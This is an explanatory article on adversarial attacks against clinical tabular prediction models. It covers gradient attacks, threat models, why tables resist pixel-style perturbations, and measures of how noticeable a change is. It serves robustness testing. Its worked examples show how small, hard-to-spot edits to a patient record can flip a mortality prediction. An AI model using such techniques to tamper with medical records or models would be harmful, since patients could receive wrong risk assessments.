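# Adversarial examples for clinical tabular data: why they are harder to construct than for images, and what follows for robustness testing

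## Adversarial examples and the patient record as a table

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong, although the right answer has not changed. In the usual illustration, a program changes the brightness of many pixels in a photograph of a cat by amounts too small to see. People still see a cat, but an image classifier that had labelled the picture "cat" now labels it "dog".

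Adversarial examples predate the image work that made them famous. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards institute NIST (2025) dates early instances to 1988 and to 2004, when researchers fooled the linear classifiers used in spam filters. Szegedy and colleagues coined the term about a decade later, when they found the same weakness in deep neural networks that classify images. Most methods since then were also developed on images. Hospitals, however, run many of their predictive models on tabular data, with one row per patient or admission and one column per named feature, such as age, creatinine or diagnosis. The image methods transfer poorly to such tables.

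In this literature, an attack is a procedure that searches for adversarial examples. A developer may attack a model to learn how badly it can fail, because a deliberate search can find failures that random testing would almost surely miss. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion cases, where a million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of hitting a failure. Any attack, including a developer's, needs a threat model, which states who could alter the input, which parts they could alter, by how much, and with what knowledge of the model.

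### The definition, and how to measure a change

Write x for the input, which to the model is a list of n numbers, y for the correct answer, and f for the model. The perturbation δ is the difference between the altered input and the original, so the altered input is x′ = x + δ. It is an adversarial example if three things hold:

D(x, x′) ≤ ε,  f(x′) ≠ y,  and the correct answer for x′ is still y.

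D is some measure of distance, and ε (epsilon) is the perturbation budget, the largest change the attack may make under that distance.

Formulas for adversarial examples often omit the last condition, label preservation. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) uses C(x) for the model's label and C\*(x) for the correct one. An untargeted attack needs an x′ close to x with C(x′) ≠ C\*(x). This compares the model's label for x′ with the correct label of the original input, without checking the correct label of x′. Carlini and colleagues openly state the assumption behind this, that small changes under D do not change the true class. The assumption is reasonable for a photograph altered by a few shades of grey, but often not for a patient.

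For D, most work uses one of three distances from the same family, the Lp norms:

‖δ‖p = (|δ₁|ᵖ + |δ₂|ᵖ + … + |δₙ|ᵖ)^(1/p)

- L0 counts how many inputs changed, whatever the size of each change. (The formula breaks down at p = 0, and the count is a convention.)
- L2 is ordinary straight-line distance, √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). It can stay small when many inputs change a little.
- L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest single change, max |δᵢ|.

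For four inputs, the perturbation (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0) has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5, and an L∞ size of 0.4. The choice of norm affects which changes an attacker can make. An L∞ budget permits a small change to every input at once, while an L0 budget permits a change of any size to a few inputs. Carlini and Wagner treat these norms as reasonable but imperfect approximations of how different two pictures look to a person. That justification is based on human vision and does not address blood tests.

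Attacks also differ in whether they fix a perturbation budget, ε. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular data, separates bounded attacks, which make the model as wrong as possible within ε, from unbounded attacks, which look for the smallest perturbation that changes the model's answer.

### Two attacks that follow the gradient

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights to reduce the loss, L, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer. With the weights held fixed, the same calculus also gives the gradient of the loss with respect to the inputs, ∇ₓL, which describes how the loss would respond to a small change in each input. It contains one number per input, giving the direction and rate at which the loss rises.

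Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, turned this into the fast gradient sign method. It takes one step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

The attacker runs the model on x, computes the gradient, keeps only the signs, and moves each input by exactly ε in the direction of its sign. The result is a corner of the box that an L∞ budget allows. For logistic regression, which is commonly used for clinical risk scores, no other perturbation in the box increases the loss more than this single step. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a logistic regression that classifies handwritten digits as 3s or 7s. With pixel values between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A change of a quarter of the full range is plainly visible, but people can still read the digits.

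A deep network's loss surface curves, so the direction that was best at x may be poor a short way off. Projected gradient descent deals with this by taking many small steps and checking the direction each time. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard test. The update is

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

and a run goes as follows.

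1. Start at a random point within the budget around x.
2. Compute the gradient at the current point and move every input by a small step α in the direction of its sign.
3. Apply the projection Π, which returns any point that has left the allowed set to the nearest point inside it. With an L∞ budget, that only means clipping each input to the range from xᵢ − ε to xᵢ + ε.
4. Repeat for a fixed number of steps, then start again from other random points and keep the most damaging result.

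The restarts guard against the search getting stuck. Mądry and colleagues ran 100,000 of them on each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured from this that no other attack relying only on gradients would do much better. Their evidence comes from smooth classifiers of handwritten digits and small photographs, so the conjecture may not hold for tabular data.

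Step 3 returns a point to the allowed set, but the formulation doesn't specify what that set is. Mądry and colleagues chose a box around the picture because it roughly captures what looks the same. For a patient, the set should contain only records that some patient could have, and returning a point to that set takes much more than clipping.

### What the attacker knows, and how to count successes

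Both methods need the gradient, which requires white-box access, meaning that the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and, in NIST's definition, the training data. With black-box access, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. If the model returns a probability, the attack is score-based, and the attacker can estimate gradients by making small changes to the input. If the model returns only the final label, the attack is decision-based, and the attacker has to search along the boundary between the two answers. According to NIST, recent black-box methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. An attacker can also train a substitute model, use full access to it to construct adversarial examples, and then try them on the real target. Grey-box access covers everything in between, such as knowing the architecture but not the weights.

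A hospital's own data scientists usually have white-box access to a model they built. Someone who can only edit a chart and read off a risk score has score-based access. Mądry and colleagues' best classifier of small photographs kept 46% accuracy against their strongest attacks and 64% against weaker black-box and transfer attacks. Carlini and colleagues argue for white-box testing because a model that withstands an attacker with full knowledge also withstands one with less, but the reverse does not follow.

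Robust accuracy, the figure in that comparison, is the share of inputs that the model still classifies correctly under attack. Attack success rate is the share of attacked inputs on which the attack makes the model err. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, a review of 53 studies, point out that the two add up to 100% when the tester calculates both using only inputs that the model originally classified correctly. Otherwise they may not. Suppose a model classifies 800 of 1,000 patients correctly, and an attack on those 800 flips 300. The attack success rate is 300/800, or 37.5%, while robust accuracy over all 1,000 is 500/1,000, or 50%. Subtracting either figure from 100% to get the other would give a result 12.5 percentage points too high.

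Papers also differ in how they use the term "attack success rate". In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) reserve it for targeted attacks, which aim at one particular wrong answer, and use "misclassification rate" for the share of predictions that change at all. Neither figure means much unless the reader knows the attack, budget and rules that produced it.

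### A patient as a row of numbers

Real clinical tables have many columns. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024), a robustness benchmark for neural networks on tables, includes an intensive-care table with 91,713 records and 186 features, used to predict whether the patient survives. A much smaller invented record is easier to follow.

The patient is a 67-year-old woman in intensive care, and the model predicts whether she will die in hospital. Her blood pressure is 118/64 mmHg. Her mean arterial pressure, an estimate of the average pressure over a heartbeat, is 82 mmHg. The table's software computes it from the blood pressure reading as (118 + 2 × 64) / 3. Haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in the blood, is 10.2 g/dL, and haematocrit, the share of blood volume made up of red cells, is 31%. Creatinine, a waste product that builds up when the kidneys fail, is 1.4 mg/dL.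 She has one admission diagnosis, pneumonia, and is not on a ventilator. Nobody has measured her lactate, a substance that rises when tissues run short of oxygen.

Few models use these raw values directly. The columns are in different units, and those with larger numbers would outweigh the rest, so the software usually scales each column by subtracting its average and dividing by its standard deviation. The averages and standard deviations below are invented, as is the patient.

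| Column | Kind | Recorded value | Average (standard deviation) | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age, years | whole number | 67 | 62 (16) | 0.31 |
| Sex | binary | female | – | 1 |
| Systolic pressure, mmHg | whole number | 118 | 120 (20) | −0.10 |
| Diastolic pressure, mmHg | whole number | 64 | 66 (10) | −0.20 |
| Mean arterial pressure, mmHg | derived | 82 | 84 (12) | −0.17 |
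| Haemoglobin, g/dL | continuous | 10.2 | 11.2 (2.0) | −0.50 |
| Haematocrit, % | continuous | 31 | 34 (6) | −0.50 |
| Creatinine, mg/dL | continuous | 1.4 | 1.5 (1.0) | −0.10 |
| Admission diagnosis | categorical | pneumonia | – | 0, 1, 0, 0 |
| Ventilated | binary | no | – | 0 |
| Lactate, mmol/L | continuous, missing | not measured | 2.0 (1.5) | 0.00, and a flag set to 1 |

Models need diagnoses as numbers, but numbering them from sepsis at 1 to stroke at 4 would imply that stroke is four times sepsis. One-hot encoding avoids this by giving each category its own position, with a 1 in the position of the patient's diagnosis and 0 in the others. If the order is sepsis, pneumonia, heart failure and stroke, then pneumonia is 0, 1, 0, 0. Silva and colleagues note that an attack can make this encoding invalid by producing a value other than 0 or 1, activating more than one position, or activating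 none. They also note that switching from one category to another always changes exactly two positions. Every change of diagnosis, such as from pneumonia to sepsis, therefore has an L0 size of 2, an L2 size of √2 and an L∞ size of 1.

The software has replaced the missing lactate with two numbers. One is the column's average, which becomes zero after scaling, and the other is a flag that marks the value as a filler. The flag can be informative, because doctors tend to order a lactate when they are worried.

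The eleven columns have become fifteen inputs, and the fast gradient sign method treats them all alike. With a budget of ε = 0.1, the gradient's signs might push age, systolic pressure and mean arterial pressure up and diastolic pressure down. In clinical units, the patient is now 68.6 years old, with a blood pressure of 120/63 and a mean arterial pressure of 83.2, but the mean calculated from that blood pressure is (120 + 2 × 63) / 3 = 82. Her diagnosis, which should be a single 1 and three 0s, might read 0.1, 0.9, −0.1, 0.1. The flags for ventilation and unmeasured lactate, which can only be 0 or 1, are now 0.1 and 0.9. The perturbation is small under L∞ and may well have changed the model's prediction, but no real patient could have this record.

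### Three senses of "harder"

People can mean quite different things when they say adversarial examples are harder to construct for tables than for images, and what a robustness test can show depends on which meaning they intend.

Some mean that adversarial examples for tables are harder to *search for*. According to NIST, images have the advantage of a continuous domain, where gradient methods apply directly. In the invented record, ventilation is either 0 or 1, so a gradient can indicate which way to change it, but the change can't be small. Rules between columns also make the search harder. Simonetto and colleagues note that satisfying them can be a non-convex or even non-differentiable problem, which defeats attacks that rely only on gradient descent.

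Adversarial examples are also harder to keep valid for patient records than for images. A valid record meets every stated constraint, whether on one column (age is a whole number) or between columns (mean arterial pressure follows from systolic and diastolic pressure). Almost any combination of pixel values is an image, even if only of noise, but most combinations of fifteen numbers could not be a patient's record. A record can be valid and still look odd to anyone who has worked on a ward. A plausible record is a valid one that a clinician would also accept as an ordinary patient's.

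Adversarial examples are also harder to define for patient records than for images. Suppose a woman's creatinine is raised from 1.4 to 3.4 and nothing else in her record changes. The record is still valid, but if the model now predicts death instead of survival, it may be right, because her kidneys are failing. Dyrmishi and colleagues make the same point with a loan application in which "employed" becomes "unemployed". This is the smallest possible change under L0, which counts the number of altered features, but it is also a good reason to refuse the loan. A stronger search algorithm doesn't solve this problem, because it still needs a definition of a successful adversarial example.

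None of these three difficulties makes a model safer. A search for adversarial examples may fail because the search method is poor. Carlini and colleagues describe defences that stop gradient attacks by spoiling the gradient, but the adversarial examples still exist and another method could find them. Ease of search also doesn't explain why models are fragile. Images have smooth inputs, hardly any validity rules and a workable definition of an adversarial example, and Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, still count robustness to small bounded perturbations of this sort as largely unsolved.

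Simonetto and colleagues trained five kinds of neural network on their intensive-care survival table, using standard training. They then ran an attack from *Constrained Adaptive Attack* (2024) that combines gradient steps with a search and must obey the table's 31 constraints. The networks' accuracy was between 72.3% and 79.8% on unaltered records, and between 5.3% and 60.9% under attack. The constraints ruled out many perturbations but still allowed plenty of damaging ones. The network with the highest accuracy on unaltered records, 79.8%, had the lowest under attack, 5.3%, so accuracy on ordinary records was no guide to robustness.

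## Why many small pixel changes add up and a few column changes do not

An attack on a photograph can change every pixel by an amount too small to see and still change the model's output substantially. Such attacks rely on five properties of images: there are very many inputs, all inputs share one scale, each can vary almost continuously, each can be changed independently, and small changes leave the picture looking the same. Patient tables lack each of these properties to some degree.

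A colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, a common size for image classifiers, is represented by 150,528 numbers, which give the brightness of red, green and blue in each pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues note that digital images often use 8 bits for each value, which discards anything finer than 1/255 of the full range. A classifier's output should therefore not depend on changes smaller than that. An attack can also change one pixel without changing its neighbours, and the result is still a valid image.

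In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) apply the fast gradient sign method to a photograph of a koala and to a record from a diabetes table. The koala looks the same afterwards, but anyone who compares the two versions of the record can spot the changes. They add that a change stands out more in a column whose values vary little from person to person.

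The table below uses the invented intensive-care patient from the previous section.

| What an image attack relies on | Columns that break it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Very many inputs | No single kind, since the whole record is short | 15 inputs, against 150,528 |
| One scale | Continuous columns with different units and spreads | A step of 0.1 standard deviations is 1.6 years of age, but 0.1 mg/dL of creatinine |
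| Almost continuous movement | Whole numbers, categories, yes/no columns, missing-value flags | Ventilation is 0 or 1 |
| Independent movement | Derived columns, one-hot groups, columns that measure related things | Mean arterial pressure follows from the blood pressure reading |
| Changes that nobody notices | Any column that a clinician reads, above all categories | Pneumonia becomes sepsis |

### How small steps add up in a linear model

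The number of inputs matters even if every column behaves like a pixel. A linear model shows why. It multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results:

s(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

Logistic regression then converts the score s into a probability. To lower the score, an attacker moves every input by ε against the sign of its weight, so inputs with positive weights go down and inputs with negative weights go up. Each input then lowers the score by ε|wᵢ|, and the total drop is

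s(x) − s(x′) = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

Adversarial pixel changes all push the score in the same direction, so their effects add up. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, because some would raise the score and others would lower it. Training on randomly perturbed images therefore did little to protect a digit classifier tested by Goodfellow and colleagues. It still misclassified 86% to 90% of adversarial images, compared with 89.4% for an ordinary classifier. Training on adversarial images cut the error to 17.9%.

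If m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs, the drop in the score equals εmn. Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that the damage can grow in proportion to n. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) corrected this in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, because weights typically shrink as inputs are added. Developers usually start training from random weights with a variance proportional to 1/n, which keeps a neuron's output from growing with the number of its inputs. A typical weight then has a size of about 1/√n, so the n weights add up to about √n and the score drops by about ε√n. This drop still grows with n, but much more slowly than in proportion to it.

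Here is the calculation for the photograph and for a table of 40 columns, all scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Photograph | Patient table |
|---|---|---|
| Number of inputs, n | 150,528 | 40 |
| Typical weight, 1/√n | 0.0026 | 0.158 |
| Sum of absolute weights, √n | 388 | 6.32 |
| Drop in score when every input moves by 1/255 | 1.52 | 0.025 |
| Step in every input for a drop of 1.52 | 0.004 (1/255) | 0.24 |

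In a logistic regression, a drop of 1.52 takes a predicted probability from 66% to 30%, while a drop of 0.025 takes it only to 65.4%. To match the effect of the smallest possible step in the photograph, an attacker has to move every column of the table by about 0.24 of its full range. If age runs from 18 to 90 and systolic pressure from 60 to 220 mmHg, that means changing them by about 17 years and 38 mmHg, with changes on the same scale in the other 38 columns. A larger table is easier to attack because each column has to move less. With 186 columns, the number of features in the intensive-care table described earlier, the step falls to 0.11 of each column's range.

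The calculation makes several assumptions:

- Both models are linear, and their typical weights equal 1/√n with the same constant.
- Every input can move by ε in either direction. This flatters the attack on the table, where many columns can't move that way.
- The same drop in score matters equally in both models. In practice, a patient whose score is already close to the decision threshold needs a much smaller push.

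The figure of 0.24 therefore compares two idealised models and doesn't predict how robust any real clinical model is.

### Experiments on the number of inputs

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the √n growth for a wide class of neural networks at the start of training, when the weights are still random. Training changes the weights, so they tested trained networks by experiment. They enlarged small photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained separate networks at each size. After ordinary training, the sum of the absolute gradients still grew with √n and the networks became more vulnerable, although their accuracy on unaltered images stayed the same. Training on adversarial examples weakened the trend, and with enough of it the trend vanished, though accuracy fell somewhat.

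Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no information, so a fairer test shrinks detailed images instead. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) did this in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, using three image collections (vegetable seeds, food, and pictures made by image generators) at 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side. They trained 192 networks, some with defences, and measured the average squared change per pixel value needed to fool each network on 90% of the images. The change needed fell as resolution rose. Because this is an average per value, attackers were not simply making a larger total change to larger images. The experiment can't show whether the effect comes from geometry and the data or from the design of the networks, and the paper leaves this open.

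Attackers often can't alter every input. In patient records, for example, they may be unable to change age or a past diagnosis. In *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023) tested attacks that could alter only a random subset of the 150,528 values in each photograph. When each altered value could change by at most ε (an L∞ budget), success depended on ε multiplied by the share of values the attack could alter, so an attack limited to a tenth of the values needed an ε ten times as large to succeed as often. Success dropped significantly only when the share fell below about 10%.

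The linear model accounts for this because fixing some inputs removes their terms from the sum and leaves the other weights unchanged. By the same rule, an attacker who can alter only 10 of the 40 columns must change each one by 0.96, nearly its full range, instead of 0.24. Godfrey and colleagues tested only images and chose their subsets at random. An attacker who picks the columns with the largest weights would need a smaller step.

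### Why the number of inputs isn't the whole explanation

The first objection to the dimension argument is that added inputs may be redundant. In *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, Tanay and Griffin (2016) point out that if weights and pixels keep their usual sizes, adding inputs increases the score and the attacker's effect on it in the same proportion. They trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s at 28 × 28 pixels and again at 200 × 200. The larger images had over 50 times as many inputs, but fooling the classifier on 99% of them took about the same change per pixel, and the change was just as visible.

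Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, reached a similar conclusion for all classifiers. They proved that replacing each pixel in an image of a digit with a block of identical pixels doesn't change the best robustness any classifier could achieve, relative to the size of the image. Ordinary training still produced more fragile networks on the enlarged images, which they attribute to weak training. The results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since adversarial training removed the effect of copied pixels in their experiment too. Shafahi and colleagues also found that classifiers of photographs with 3,072 inputs were far easier to attack than classifiers of enlarged digits with 3,136, so the complexity of the data mattered more than the number of inputs.

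Shafahi and colleagues also derived a guarantee that shows where redundancy enters. Suppose that the inputs run from 0 to 1, that a classifier assigns a class at most half of the possible inputs, and that the density of that class is nowhere higher than U. A random member of the class is then either already misclassified or has an adversarial example within an L2 distance of ε, with a probability of at least

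1 − U · e^(−πε²) / (2πε)

This version of the formula includes a correction by Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues. Moving all 150,528 values of an image by 1/255 gives an L2 distance of 1.52. With U = 1, its lowest possible value, the guaranteed probability is above 99.99%. Moving 40 columns by 1/255 gives a distance of only 0.025, and the formula's result is below zero, so it guarantees nothing. But U = 1 describes images of pure noise. In real images the pixels are correlated, which concentrates each class in a small part of the space and makes U very large. When Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues used estimates from their own images, the result was again below zero. The guarantee therefore can't explain why attacks on real images succeed.

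Clinical tables also contain redundancy. In the invented record, an attack can change three blood pressure columns independently if it ignores the formula for mean arterial pressure, but only two if it satisfies the formula.

The linear argument also treats trained networks as linear, which they aren't. This matters less for changes as small as those made to pixels. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues attacked networks with steps of 0.5% of the pixel range and found that the size of the gradient predicted vulnerability almost perfectly, even against attacks that recompute the gradient as they go. The 24% step that the linear argument implies for a table is nearly 50 times as large, and the gradient may change direction several times over that distance. The argument is therefore least reliable for the large steps that tables would require.

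A model can also be fragile with very few inputs if its score changes steeply. This can happen, as Tanay and Griffin describe, when a classifier's decision boundary is tilted along a direction in which the data barely vary. The tilt hardly reduces accuracy on ordinary data, but it brings the boundary very close to the data, so a small change in that direction moves a data point across it.

Haemoglobin and haematocrit could give a clinical model such a direction, because they normally rise and fall together. If a logistic regression gives scaled haemoglobin a weight of +10 and scaled haematocrit a weight of −10, the two terms nearly cancel for most patients, and the model may look accurate. Lowering the invented patient's haemoglobin from 10.2 to 10.0 g/dL and raising her haematocrit from 31% to 31.6% moves each by a tenth of a standard deviation. The score drops by 2, which cuts her predicted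 risk of death from 66% to 21%, a larger change than all the pixels together produced in the earlier calculation.

These weights are invented, and strong regularisation, which penalises large weights during training, would discourage them. But they show that a model can be vulnerable even when each record has few features. The intensive-care network whose accuracy fell from 79.8% to 5.3% under attack had only 186 features, although we can't tell from that result whether a steep boundary was the cause.

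### Chest X-rays and the limits of the image evidence

Medical images have the properties that image attacks rely on, and several early tests on chest X-rays reported attack success rates of 99% or 100%, but the testing was narrow. Ghamizi, Cordy and colleagues reviewed 16 papers published from 2018 to 2021 in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness of Chest X-ray Classification*. Each paper used only one X-ray dataset. Nine tested only one network architecture, and nine reduced diagnosis to a choice between two answers.

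Ghamizi and colleagues' tests covered 18 diseases, three collections of X-rays and seven models. They attacked the models using projected gradient descent with 25 steps and a budget of 1/255, then measured how often a model's top diagnosis was still correct. This robust accuracy ranged from 0.88% to 34.38%, depending on the model and the source of the images. The ranking of the models depended on the measure. On X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the model trained on that collection ranked first by top diagnosis but fourth of six by the three highest-ranked diagnoses. When the attack targeted diseases that rarely occur together, the same model's robust accuracy by top diagnosis fell from 13.78% to 2.69%. Radiologists also disagree about some of the images, so the correct diagnosis for those images is uncertain.

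Robust accuracy by top diagnosis rose from 3.84% to 8.06% as the budget grew, which points to a fault in the attack. True robustness can't improve as the budget grows, because every change allowed under a small budget is also allowed under a larger one. Ghamizi and colleagues suggest that 25 steps were too few to search the larger space. If so, the attack missed adversarial examples within the budget, even on images, where it could follow the gradient freely.

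## Measuring how far a changed record is from the original

The chest X-ray attacks could change each pixel by at most 1/255 of the brightness range, a limit that means the same thing for every pixel. The fields in a patient's record have no common unit, so any measure of distance between two records has to weigh years, milligrams and diagnoses against one another. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and each assumes something about who will inspect the altered record and what they will notice.

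### Units, ranges and skew

With raw values, every Lp norm treats one more year of age and one more mg/dL of creatinine as equally large changes. An extra year is a small change, but an extra 1 mg/dL would mean that the invented patient had lost a large part of her kidney function. The distance also depends on the units. Many laboratories report creatinine in micromoles per litre, where the same rise is 88, so an attack could be within the distance limit in one country and far over it in another.

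Dividing each change by the column's range removes the units, but changes of equal scaled size can still differ in clinical importance. Suppose platelet counts run from 5 to 1,005 thousand per microlitre of blood and creatinine from 0.3 to 15.3 mg/dL. An increase of a tenth of the range could take a platelet count from 250 to 350, both of which are normal, or creatinine from 1.4 to 2.9, which doctors would treat as a sign of acute kidney injury. The starting point also matters, because a platelet change of the same size, from 110 to 10, puts a patient at risk of spontaneous bleeding.

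A column's range also depends only on its smallest and largest values. If someone types a creatinine of 1.40 as 140, a tenth of the range grows from 1.5 to 14 mg/dL.

A single bad entry affects the standard deviation less. In their study of imperceptibility, He and colleagues divide the change in each numeric column by that column's standard deviation and call the sum of the results sensitivity. This measure suits an inspector who knows how much patients differ from one another, but a nurse who weighed a patient yesterday compares today's weight with yesterday's. If weight has a standard deviation of 20 kg across patients, an overnight loss of 10 kg counts as only half a standard deviation, yet the nurse would query it at once.

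Standard deviations are also a misleading unit of distance for skewed columns. A few patients with very high creatinine inflate the standard deviation, so a dangerous rise in another patient looks small. Taking logarithms helps, because doubling from 1.4 to 2.8 then counts as the same change as doubling from 4 to 8. This is closer to how doctors read creatinine, but it would make little sense for age.

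### Counting, weighting and pricing changes

Another measure is L0, the number of altered columns. *Addressing Key Challenges of Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Tabular Domain* (Itzhakev, Giloni and colleagues, 2024) argues that L2 and L∞ are meaningful only when all columns are numeric and share a scale, while L0 reflects the practical effort of altering a record. L0 is suitable when an inspector compares each entry with the original and finds every difference equally suspicious.

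Counting changed columns can make a physiologically inconsistent record seem closer to the original than a consistent one. Raising haemoglobin alone changes one column, while raising haematocrit with it, as would happen in the body, changes two.

Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, start from a different inspector, an expert who checks the important columns first. Their example is a loan officer who looks closely at an applicant's income and hardly at the number of pets. Their attack, LowProFool, therefore gives each column a weight vᵢ for its importance and minimises

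L(x + δ, t) + λ · √((v₁δ₁)² + … + (vₙδₙ)²)

where t is the answer the attacker wants and λ sets how heavily visible changes count against the attack. At each step, the program follows the gradient of this sum and clips every column to its observed range. When the steps run out, it keeps the version with the smallest weighted change among those that fooled the model.

Ballet and colleagues tested LowProFool on four credit datasets, with 250 test records from each. It fooled neural networks on 86% to 97% of the records, while DeepFool, an image attack that looks for the shortest way across the decision boundary, fooled them on nearly 100%. On one German dataset, LowProFool's changes were 1.6 times as long as DeepFool's in ordinary L2 distance, but half as large after weighting. LowProFool minimises the weighted size and DeepFool doesn't, so this result shows that the search works, but no expert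 looked at the changes to test whether they would go unnoticed. The changes were arguably not small on an Australian dataset, where the average weighted change was nearly four times the distance from an applicant to the most similar other applicant.

The weights are the measure's main weakness for clinical use. Ballet and colleagues had no expert's weights, so for simplicity they used the absolute correlation between each column and the outcome. Correlation measures straight-line relationships, but many laboratory values are dangerous when too low or too high. If patients with low and high potassium both die more often, for example, potassium's correlation with death may be close to zero, although doctors check it early. Suppose the absolute correlation is 0.02 for potassium and 0.40 for age, with standard deviations of 0.6 mmol/L and 16 years. Raising potassium from 4.0 to 7.0 mmol/L, a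 level that can stop the heart, then has a weighted size of 5 × 0.02 = 0.10. Adding four years to the patient's age has the same weighted size, 0.25 × 0.40 = 0.10.

He et al. ran LowProFool on a diabetes table with 768 records and a breast cancer table with 569, and reported success rates of 73% to 76% and 97% to 98%, respectively. Their success rate counts every altered record that the model misclassifies, including any it had already misclassified before the change. If an attack flipped every prediction, the wrong ones would become right, so the success rate would equal the model's original accuracy. That accuracy was 75% to 77% for diabetes and 97% to 98% for breast cancer, so LowProFool may have flipped nearly every record in both tables.

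Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, drop the inspector altogether. They ask whether changing a payment from $200 to $201, or the paying device from an Android phone to an iPhone, is imperceptible, and conclude that the question has no clear answer. Their budget limits what the changes cost the attacker:

c(x, x′) = c₁(x₁, x₁′) + c₂(x₂, x₂′) + … + cₙ(xₙ, xₙ′) ≤ ε

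Each cᵢ is the price of changing feature i, for instance in dollars. The feature can be categorical or numeric, and raising a value can cost more than lowering it. The budget can also vary by record, because an attacker who stands to gain $2,000 can afford to spend more than one who stands to gain $200. If the attacker might get caught, the expected loss is subtracted from the gain.

Kireev and colleagues tested this on Twitter bots, card payments and home loans, but not on clinical data. In the payments data, the attacker could change the card type, email domain and device type. Against one neural network, the attacker could change the model's answer for nearly every payment, at an average profit of $125. The tests treated the changeable columns as independent and avoided columns that depend on one another. Avoiding such columns would be difficult in a patient's record.

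Pricing each change makes sense for a hospital if someone might edit records for gain, for example to inflate a bill. Changing a diagnosis code takes a few keystrokes, while changing a laboratory result may mean tampering with a second system. Accidental errors, such as typing mistakes or readings from a faulty analyser, have no price, so the method can't set a budget for them. Kireev and colleagues also don't require a changed record to keep its true label. That is reasonable for fraud, since a fraudulent payment remains fraudulent whichever phone sent it, but not for patient records.

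### Columns that move together

All of these measures add up or compare changes column by column, so none of them registers that haemoglobin and haematocrit normally rise and fall together. The Mahalanobis distance does. It is

d = √(δᵀ Σ⁻¹ δ)

where Σ is the covariance matrix, a table of how much each column varies and how strongly each pair varies together. For two standardised columns with correlation ρ, and changes of a and b standard deviations, it becomes

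d = √((a² − 2ρab + b²) / (1 − ρ²))

Assume a correlation of 0.95 between haemoglobin and haematocrit, and start from the average patient in the invented table, with 11.2 g/dL and 34%.

- If both rise by 0.5 standard deviations, to 12.2 g/dL and 37%, the distance is √((0.25 − 0.475 + 0.25) / 0.0975) = √0.256, or about 0.51.
- If haemoglobin rises by 0.5 and haematocrit falls by 0.5, to 12.2 g/dL and 31%, the distance is √((0.25 + 0.475 + 0.25) / 0.0975) = √10, or about 3.16.

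The straight-line distance is 0.71 for both changes. The Mahalanobis distance differs because it divides each change by how much patients vary in that direction. The variance is 1.95 in the direction where both columns rise together and 0.05 in the direction where one rises and the other falls.

If the data follow a multivariate normal distribution, patients' squared distances from the average follow a chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom per column. For two columns, 95% of patients have a squared distance below 5.99, or a distance below 2.45. The mismatched record's distance is well above that cut-off.

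The table below applies four measures to these two changes and to a rise in creatinine from 1.5 to 3.5 mg/dL. It assumes ranges of 16 g/dL for haemoglobin, 48 percentage points for haematocrit and 15 mg/dL for creatinine, and no correlation between creatinine and the other two columns.

| Measure | Both rise | One rises, one falls | Creatinine rises | Inspector it suits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest change, as a share of the range | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.13 | Knows only each column's lowest and highest values |
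| Straight-line distance in standard deviations | 0.71 | 0.71 | 2.00 | Knows how much patients differ in each column |
| Number of changed columns | 2 | 2 | 1 | Has the original record to compare |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.51 | 3.16 | 2.00 | Knows which values normally go together |

He and colleagues propose seven properties of an imperceptible attack. Four have formulas: deviation (the Mahalanobis distance), proximity (an Lp norm), sparsity (the number of changed columns) and sensitivity. Their benchmark, *TabAttackBench*, uses these four to measure imperceptibility. The other three require someone to read individual records and check that fixed facts such as date of birth have not changed, that every value is possible, and that related columns still agree.

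This version of deviation is the distance between the altered record and the original, but the 95% cut-off applies to the distance between a record and the average patient. The two distances are equal in the example only because it starts from the average patient.

Even with correlations included, the cut-off misses some damaging attacks. In the previous section, lowering haemoglobin and raising haematocrit by 0.1 standard deviations each misled the model with steep weights. That change has a Mahalanobis distance of 0.63, over four times its straight-line distance, but the altered record is only 0.81 from the average patient, far inside the cut-off of 2.45.

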